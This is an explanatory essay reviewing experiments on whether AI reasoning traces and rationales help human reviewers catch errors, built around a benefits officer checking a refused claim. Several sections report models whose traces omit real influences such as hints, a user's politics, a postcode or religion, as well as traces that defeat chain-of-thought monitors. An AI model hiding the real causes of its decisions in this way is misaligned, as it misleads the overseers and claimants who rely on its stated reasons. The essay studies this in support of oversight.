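In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answer texts that users would read. These rates depend on the scoring method. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

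Hints planted in a question are unusually easy to spot. A benefits agent would more often come across an irrelevant influence in a document it had fetched. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested that situation on 15 openly available models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the model also sees signs of the user's politics, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. The signs take the form of a plain summary or of raw emails, notes and browsing history.

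When an answer followed the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor it. For every model, traces recorded this decision less often when signs of the preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The test is stricter than Young's because a passing mention of the user's politics doesn't count as recording a decision.

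Some researchers had argued that reasoning traces would be dependable when a problem was too hard for a model to solve without one. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Their tasks included a difficult medical diagnosis. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. Among correct diagnoses with a necessary trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, but almost none of the traces mentioned it. Sex can be a legitimate clue to a disease, so this is evidence that the traces left out an influence on the diagnosis, not that the diagnosis was unfair.

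Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful, even though no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. For three small models, they replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had contributed to the result.

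They also generated 128 traces per question and estimated how often a set of 16 would include at least one that mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, the estimate was nearly 90%, but larger sets made little difference for hints in formatting or metadata. The objection is a good reason not to dismiss traces, but it helps the officer less. She sees only one text, and if it leaves out the postcode, it misleads her as much by being incomplete as it would by being unfaithful.

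### What an unfaithful rationale can still reveal

A reviewer can still check the claims in an unfaithful rationale. The officer can challenge the March 2026 date whether or not the model relied on it. She could also object to a rationale that counts March 2025 to June 2026 as ten months, or one that cites a page with nothing about how long the difficulties lasted.

But a false reason doesn't prove the output is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct length, 13, without acknowledging the change. The final answer is correct, so a reviewer who rejected it because of the 16 would be making a mistake.

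The officer therefore has to check whether the refusal is still right once the error in the rationale is corrected. If the difficulties began in March 2025, they have lasted more than twelve months and the refusal is wrong. If the doctor's note had dated them from January 2026, the rationale would still have been wrong, but the refusal could have been right.

### Finding a hidden cause

Checking the rationale won't expose the postcode, and asking the model why it recommended refusal would only produce more generated text.

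In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden causes of decisions by giving seven language models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the ground that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. A reviewer who saw only one of these rationales would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

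Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

The benefits office could run 1,000 old claims twice, changing only the postcode. Suppose 60 recommendations change, with 45 claims refused only under postcode A and 15 refused only under postcode B. If the postcode made no difference, random variation should produce about 30 of each. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, compares the two counts:

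(45 − 15)² ÷ (45 + 15) = 15

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 10,000 times. The office could conclude that postcode A raises the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, a difference no officer would notice in her own caseload. Simply comparing refusal rates between the two areas would be easier but less reliable, because their residents may also differ in health.

This method finds only the causes that someone thinks to test. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read roughly 30 applications and suggest possible causes. It suggested some that earlier researchers had not tested, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing.

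The result also doesn't identify which refusals the postcode decided, because language models can give different answers to the same file. Suppose that over many runs the model recommends refusal for one file 30% of the time with the real postcode and 24% with another. Then the postcode influenced at least (30 − 24) ÷ 30, or 20%, of the refusals. Bürger and colleagues use this fraction as a minimum and say that it can't show whether any single response was affected. If the recommendation changed with the postcode on every run, as in the running example, the office would have strong evidence about that claim, which the officer could not get by reading the file.

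### Explanations that failed to expose bias

A model explanation might reveal what a rationale leaves out. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

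Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

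| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias. But a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and discount its prediction. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have recovered over half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

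Heatmaps may also add little when nobody has biased the model. A literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

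Maria De-Arteaga, who also led the Allegheny County study, and her colleagues tested explanations that highlight words. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, an AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Some participants saw job-related words highlighted, and others saw gender-related words highlighted.

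Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighting marked gender-related words, but those overrides were no more accurate. Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate than no explanation at all. The highlighting seems to have changed how willing people were to reject an output, without helping them tell which outputs were wrong. People who saw job-related words highlighted often assumed that the AI had no gender bias, but the words could not show that. ScienceBlog gives no sample size, so it is hard to say how large an improvement the experiment could have missed.

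A later experiment used a much cruder bias. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. Each of 83 lay participants judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts and similar past candidates. All of this information was accurate.

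When the model was wrong, the third group followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. People in the group with the least information were the most likely to raise concerns about race or gender (12 of 28). Nobody fully worked out the rule. The researchers deliberately left out scores showing which facts the model used, so their result shows the harm of irrelevant detail, but not that an honest feature attribution would fail.

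Other studies suggest that people can respond to bias when a display points to it directly. In a small study in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), participants were asked to rate how far a hate-speech detector seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes, so they knew what to look for. Some kinds of highlighting helped them judge this.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed 48 lay participants a chart of the AI's ethnic bias beside its advice on parole. With both, the participants' decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than their unaided decisions, but only marginally fairer than with the advice alone. The researchers had balanced the advice, which may explain most of the gain, and had generated the bias readings at random. A real chart would have to come from comparing many cases,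 which can reveal a hidden cause.

### Must a reviewer understand the model to challenge it?

People often argue that nobody can challenge a system they don't understand. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. To challenge an output, a reviewer must show that something is wrong with it.
2. To show that, she must show a fault in how the system reached it.
3. To show such a fault, she must know how the system reached the output.
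4. Only a model explanation can tell her that.
5. So without a model explanation, she can't challenge the output.

The late letter is a counterexample to the second premise, because the letter proves that the claimant qualifies, however the model reached its recommendation. The second premise is more convincing in the postcode case, where the complaint is that the process was unfair, which would stand even if the refusal were correct. But the fourth premise fails in that case, because rerunning the model on the same files with different postcodes reveals the postcode's effect without anyone looking inside the model.

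A weaker version of the argument is that reviewers who don't understand a system will defer to it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes this concern, including the fear that clinicians will treat an opaque system as an authority and reverse their own correct decisions. That may well happen, but the experiments with heatmaps and highlighted words give little reason to expect such explanations to prevent it.

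The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods can't tell a clinician whether to trust a particular output, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

The Jabbour trial supports their doubts about heatmaps. But validation tests the system as a whole, while the officer has to decide about one file. Validation can also miss discrimination if nobody compares groups. The bar-exam model in the study by Correll and colleagues was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

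Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. The bar-exam model shows why this is appealing, since its whole rule fits in a sentence and anyone who read it would see the discrimination.

But a readable scoring table can't interpret sixty pages of letters. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have built language models whose internal workings are easier to trace, but these would currently have to be impractically large to match an ordinary model's abilities. The benefits office could instead have a language model extract the dates and diagnoses, then use a readable rule to make the recommendation. The postcode could then affect the result only by leading the model to distort or omit a fact, and the officer could check for that against the file.

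John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that critics hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. A caseworker's written reasons, like a model's, may be a rationalisation. Barez and colleagues agree that people rationalise but defend the higher standard for AI. They argue that people in critical jobs are cross-examined against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's trace unchecked. Training can also teach a model to leave an aim out of its trace, and researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

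The point about cross-examination is a reason to check an AI's statements as strictly as a colleague's, and reviewers can do that without an explanation of the model. The scale of a model's use is a better reason to hold it to a higher standard. A caseworker's prejudice affects only the claims she handles, while the model's response to a postcode can affect every claim in the office. But the model is also easier to test, because the office can give it the same file again with a different postcode, whereas a caseworker would remember the file.

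## Whether stated reasons help reviewers find errors

A rationale could help the officer even if it doesn't give the model's actual reasons for recommending refusal, for instance by leading her to the line in the file that the model misread. It could also lead her to drop a doubt she would otherwise have followed up. Experimenters can test which happens more often by showing some reviewers the reasons and others only the output.

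In early studies, people who saw an AI's explained predictions usually did better than people working alone, but this does not show that the explanations helped them find the AI's errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight such studies and found that the person and the AI together did not beat the AI alone in any of them. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much better than the reviewer, anything that makes her follow it more often will raise her accuracy, even an explanation with no information about where the AI goes wrong.

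Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on every task, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

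Unfaithful explanations can't be the only reason. In a pilot with beer reviews, the highlighting came directly from the weights of a simple model, so it showed what had influenced the prediction. People still followed the AI more often when it was wrong. More recent experiments replace highlighted words with fluent prose from language models, which may be more persuasive and is less likely to be faithful.

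### Screening entries to a health challenge

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations submitted to a global health challenge, making 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go forward. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

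The team has described this experiment in several versions that differ in what they report. An earlier one, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Rationales made no significant difference when the AI recommended a pass, or a fail on a criterion that evaluators could settle from facts. When the AI recommended a fail on a matter of judgement, evaluators who saw a rationale were 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation. The 72 experts responded much like the 156 community screeners, so expertise gave no obvious protection.

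In the 2025 conference version, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially a recommendation to reject. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working unaided, but adding rationales did not improve decisions further.

The 2026 version is less favorable to rationales. It found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, according to Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", which means correctly overruling a wrong recommendation. A business blog post, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw rationales, compared with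 54% when they worked without the AI. The 54% shows how often evaluators would have reached the AI's verdict anyway.

Both the 2025 and the 2026 versions found no quality gain from rationales over bare recommendations, so that result is firmer than the evidence that rationales do harm. The 2025 abstract reported that both AI groups outperformed unaided evaluators, and it mentioned only "concerning evidence" about the rejection of promising, unconventional ideas. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the number of extra entries that evaluators wrongly rejected. Also, a "wrong" rejection here means one that four experts disagreed with, and nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

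The effect is worrying for the benefits office because it appeared in recommendations to reject on matters of judgement, such as refusing a claim because the medical evidence is too weak. A refused claimant may also have nowhere else to go, whereas evaluators at MIT Solve could expect a rejected team with a good idea to apply elsewhere.

### Reading the reasons instead of the file

The 2026 version of the MIT Solve study, as Wright quotes it, attributes the loss of productive overrides to people reading persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded something similar more directly, by tracking participants' eyes as they considered an AI's advice on a shift plan. When an explanation was on the screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were deciding about. They welcomed the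 explanations, but their acceptance of the advice and their confidence did not change significantly.

If the benefits officer spends three of her fifteen minutes on the rationale, she has twelve left for the file. The rationale would have to direct her to the parts of the file that matter well enough to make up for the lost time. If it sums up the medical evidence neatly, she may feel that she has already read the evidence itself.

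Some of the MIT Solve data suggest that rationales don't always have this effect. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, particularly if they were given a rationale. But clicking may not have caused the overrides, because the researchers did not assign people to click more or less, and an evaluator who already doubts a recommendation has more reason to look around the screen.

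### Arguments for the answer, and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues chose participants who could not easily check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

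Participants saw the answer alone, or the answer with a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument in its favour, or arguments for and against it. The published accuracy figures show how many wrong answers each group accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. With the answer alone, accuracy was 53.8% and people accepted 60.9% of right answers, so they must have rejected

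2 × 53.8% − 60.9% = 46.7%

of the wrong ones and accepted the other 53.3%. The same calculation for every group gives the table below. It also shows d′ and c, with a higher c meaning more reluctance to reject.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
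| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The figures don't support the abstract's strong wording, which describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative" and two-sided explanations as the only kind that helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace were exactly as accurate as those who saw both sides, and their d′ was slightly higher. However, the trace made people more willing to accept answers in general, while the two-sided explanation left their overall willingness roughly unchanged.

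The differences in wrong answers accepted are also too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. Each group of 25 made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing both sides rather than the answer alone would run from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The interval for the largest difference, between one-sided and two-sided arguments, would run from about −2 to 25 points. The true intervals are probably wider because each person judged four wrong answers, so the judgements were not independent. Detecting a difference of 6 points reliably would take roughly 240 people per group.

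Separate figures in the paper differ slightly from this calculation. In these figures, people accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with the answer alone and 54.0% with the trace, so the trace didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers. The best-supported effect in the experiment is that traces and one-sided arguments helped people accept more right answers, by 14 or 15 points.

Other researchers have had to soften similar claims. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues first warned of a "Persuasion Paradox", then published a revision in which how often people recovered from AI errors did not differ significantly (p = .055).

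Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. The published figures imply that they rejected about 16% of wrong answers with helpful traces and about 78% of wrong answers with unhelpful ones. They also rejected 11% of right answers when the trace seemed helpful and nearly half when it didn't. A trace that a reader finds unhelpful may be a weak warning sign, since about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful ones. Participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

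Two-sided explanations are still worth testing in a larger study. A one-sided explanation gives the reviewer only reasons to accept the output, so she has to find any reasons against it herself. In the refused claim, an argument against refusal might be that the doctor's note dates the difficulties to March 2025, which the officer could confirm in seconds. The argument could not include the late letter, because the model never had it.

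A language model can argue against a correct refusal as well as a wrong one. Showing reviewers both sides therefore helps only if the case against wrong outputs is usually stronger, or easier to confirm, than the case against right ones. Otherwise reviewers will reject more right outputs along with more wrong ones. In the beer-review pilot by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting the evidence for both possible verdicts made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they performed better overall when only the evidence for the AI's verdict was highlighted.

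Familiarity with the problem may matter too. Among people who said they might solve a problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with both sides. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. Few participants claimed to know an answer, so the second difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, an experienced officer might gain less from a two-sided explanation than a new officer, or even be distracted by it.

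### Neutral and persuasive wording

If rationales mislead reviewers by being persuasive, more persuasive ones should mislead them more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 people. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 cases, one at a time, and for each saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter of participants saw no rationale, and the others saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive one, which appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

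The researchers preregistered the prediction that more persuasive rationales would lower accuracy. Accuracy did not fall significantly as persuasiveness increased, nor did it differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44). Rationales did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Neutral rationales increased this most clearly, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect, possibly because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off.

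The AI was right about two-thirds of the time on students and nearly three-quarters of the time on incomes, so following it more often should have made people more accurate if the extra cases were typical. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in following the AI came from cases where it was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not rise. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. People who saw only the prediction were better at following the AI selectively.

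Participants also had little to gain from these rationales, because they worked from the same table as the AI and a rationale could only identify which facts in it seemed to matter. Someone who read that a student would probably pass because he studies for five to ten hours a week could check the hours in the table but not whether he would pass. The participants were members of the public, and a teacher who had seen hundreds of students might have found more to dispute in the rationales.

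In this experiment, a plainly worded rationale increased reliance at least as much as a persuasive one, so an office may not solve the problem by telling its model to write plainly. Removing sales talk may still be sensible for other reasons.

### Which flaws readers notice

In the experiments described so far, participants judged the output. In two others, participants were asked to find faults in the reasoning, which shows more directly what a reader can learn from it.

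Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by either removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error. These are the figures from the 2026 revision, with d′ calculated from them.

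| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Readers can identify a contradiction or check an invented detail against the picture. A missing step is harder to notice because nothing in the text marks the omission. In a rationale for refusing a claim, the officer could notice that the difficulties are dated to March 2025 but counted as lasting less than a year by September 2026. She would find it harder to notice that the rationale doesn't take into account what the claimant's carer wrote.

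Missing steps may also be the most common flaw. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine 200 explanations from each of six models, omissions accounted for roughly 56% to 68% of the flaws it found. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious. Participants may therefore have noticed some of the planted omissions but judged them unimportant.

On a seven-point scale, people who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict about as much (4.08) as people shown reasoning without a flaw (4.21). Those who reported a flaw agreed less (3.30). Noticing a flaw may make people doubt the verdict, or people who dislike a verdict may look harder for flaws. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and because the scenarios were moral ones, participants often had an opinion before they read any reasoning.

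Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when it contained hedges such as "might", 47.0% when it was neutral, and 40.5% when it contained confident phrases such as "without doubt". The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages seem to combine cases with flawed and intact reasoning, since they average about 46%, while the rates for the three planted flaws average 58%. Confident wording may have made people worse at finding flaws, or only less willing to report one, whether or not it was there.

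A parallel test on AI models suggests that listing the kinds of error to look for helps find missing steps. Models detected 31% of omissions when asked in general terms whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of intact reasoning. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions detected 90% of them but produced false alarms on 50% of intact reasoning. The list improved the models' ability to tell flawed reasoning from intact reasoning, while the narrower prompt mainly made them more likely to report an error in either. Park and colleagues did not test whether a list would help people in the same way.

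### The format people prefer

How reasoning is laid out can affect how well people find a mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 present its solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, then planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through class announcements at the researchers' university, tried to identify the faulty step and later chose the format they liked best.

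| Format | Chosen as best (of 50 people) | Planted errors located | Correct solutions flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then filled in | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

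The most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was among the worst for locating errors. A plan outlines the solution, so a reader may check that the two match and pay less attention to whether each step is right. That would resemble how the software developers mentioned earlier treated an agent's plan as a description of its work, but Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The paper's percentages suggest that each is based on only about 20 to 26 judgements. With samples that small, the 38-point gap between plain text and the planned format would have a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 61 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The gap in false alarms could well be due to chance, because it may be a difference of only two people versus five. The paper gives no significance tests for either gap.

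Lim and colleagues present the results as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them, but only two more people chose the planned format than chose plain text. More structure also doesn't always seem to make errors harder to find, since people located 90.5% of them when the solution was a series of smaller problems. That format is harder to compare with the others because it also included planted errors in the factual questions, which most of the others did not.

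All the planted errors were visible slips, and participants knew they were looking for errors. A benefits officer reading a rationale mainly to decide a claim would probably do worse. Still, the experiment is good evidence that readers can find a mistake that is visible in written reasoning, and that an office should choose the format by testing it rather than by asking officers which they prefer. Ratings of the text are no substitute for such a test either. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, note that explanations written by language models already score highly on plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility, but describe such texts in their title as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

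### Asking the AI to defend its answer

A reviewer who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to justify that answer. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants who did this while using GPT-4 on a business problem. When the consultants tried to check its output by challenging it, the model often responded with more arguments for accepting it.

This may not apply to reviewers today, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models may concede more readily or argue better. The business problem also had no clear right answer, so it is hard to tell when the model was talking a consultant out of a sound objection and when it was correctly defending a good recommendation. A model that always gave way would be no better, because it would abandon right answers as easily as wrong ones.

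The model's reply tells a reviewer more if the model responds differently when it is wrong. In the 100 benefit files with 20 wrong outputs, suppose that the model backs down on 12 of the wrong ones when the officer asks whether it is sure, but also on 40 of the 80 right ones. Of the 52 files on which it backed down, 12, or 23%, were wrong. The officer started with a 20% chance of error, so she has learned almost nothing. If the model had backed down on only 8 of the right ones, 60% of the files on which it backed down would have been wrong. An office could measure this on old claims whose correct result it knows.

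An officer can learn more by asking the model a question whose answer she can look up. If she asks which page shows when the claimant's difficulties began, she can turn to that page and see the date, March 2025. Her check doesn't depend on whether the model apologises or argues.

### Better judgement or more acceptance

Stated reasons changed how well reviewers told wrong outputs from right ones (d′) in some experiments, but only how readily reviewers accepted outputs (c) in others.

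| Comparison | Telling wrong from right | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation or confidence alone (Bansal and colleagues) | No significant gain in accuracy | Higher |
| Rationale or bare recommendation (Lane and colleagues) | No gain in decision quality | Higher, mainly for rejections |
| Rationale or prediction alone (Marusich and colleagues) | No significant gain in accuracy, possible loss | Higher |
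| Trace or answer alone (Palod and colleagues) | Possibly better | Higher |
| Both sides or answer alone (Palod and colleagues) | Possibly better | Little change |
| Confident or hedged wording (Park and colleagues) | Unknown | Higher |
| Plain steps or plan and solution (Lim and colleagues) | Better with plain steps | Unclear |

In the three largest experiments that compared reasons with no reasons, reviewers given reasons accepted more outputs but were not significantly more accurate. The experiments used different tasks, models and kinds of reviewer, which makes the pattern more convincing than any single result. The evidence that reasons may improve judgement comes from much smaller studies. The clearest of these, by Lim and colleagues, compared one format with another and asked people to find a flaw, so it can't show that reviewers make better decisions with reasons than without them.

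Bringing acceptance of the AI's answers back down would still have helped the people who answered the law-school questions very little. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis showed that following the AI too often had hurt their performance only slightly.

An increase in acceptance alone can even reduce the total number of errors. The selective officer in the earlier example left 16 errors, 8 wrongful refusals and 8 unwarranted awards. If rationales made her more willing to accept refusals without changing her d′, she might reject only 4 of the 80 right refusals and catch only about 9 of the 20 wrong ones. That would leave about 15 errors, and the office could report that rationales had improved its accuracy. But while unwarranted awards would have fallen from 8 to 4, wrongful refusals would have risen from 8 to 11, so three more disabled people would have gone without a benefit they were owed.

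## When a reason is cheaper to check than the answer

Checking an argument about a law-school question takes about as much work as answering the question, because a reader who doubts the argument has to reason through the question again. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations fail reviewers for this reason. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that faithfulness matters much less for a single decision.

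Their main example is a maze. A person may have to try every passage to find out whether a maze has a way through, but anyone shown a path can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call evidence that is slow to find but quick to check a certificate. Two explanations in the same format can differ in how much they help a reader check the answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest of the review to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

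Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation was checkable and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The explanation was not checkable in 24 cases. In 21 of these, the pair did not do better. In the other three it did, but it did equally well when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In all five cases with checkable explanations, which included mazes and trivia questions, the pair did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld judged checkability themselves, after the results were public, and did not measure how long any check took.

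### What a check costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats accepting an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose from a mistake. They accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

Suppose an AI's outputs are wrong 10% of the time, a missed error takes 60 minutes to fix later, and redoing the task takes 10 minutes and always gives the right answer. The table shows the average time per output, in minutes and including later fixes, for the alternatives to redoing every task.

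| What the reviewer does | Checking | Missed errors | Redoing caught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2-minute check that exposes 70% of errors | 2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 7-minute check that exposes 70% of errors | 7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| 2-minute check that exposes 20% of errors | 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 |

(Without the time spent redoing caught errors, the three checks cost 3.8, 8.8 and 6.8 minutes, and the ranking is the same.) Only the quick check that exposes most errors is cheaper than accepting everything. A reviewer who counts costs will skip the other two. In general, a check is worth making if it takes less time than

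error rate × share of errors exposed × (cost of a missed error − cost of redoing the task).

For a check that exposes 70% of errors, that limit is 0.1 × 0.7 × 50, or 3.5 minutes. If the AI improved until only 4% of its outputs were wrong, the limit would fall to 1.4 minutes, and the 2-minute check would take more time than it saves on average.

The calculation also depends on who is harmed by a missed error. In the benefits office, a wrongful refusal mostly harms the claimant. If a missed error takes up only 10 minutes of the officer's own time, the bracket in the formula is zero, and no check is worth her time, however good the explanation is.

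### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall.

The drawn path did not measurably reduce how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium-sized mazes, although the researchers had expected it to in the medium ones. It did in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids. People who received the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it drawn, and about as many as people who saw no path. The directions held the same information but took more work to follow.

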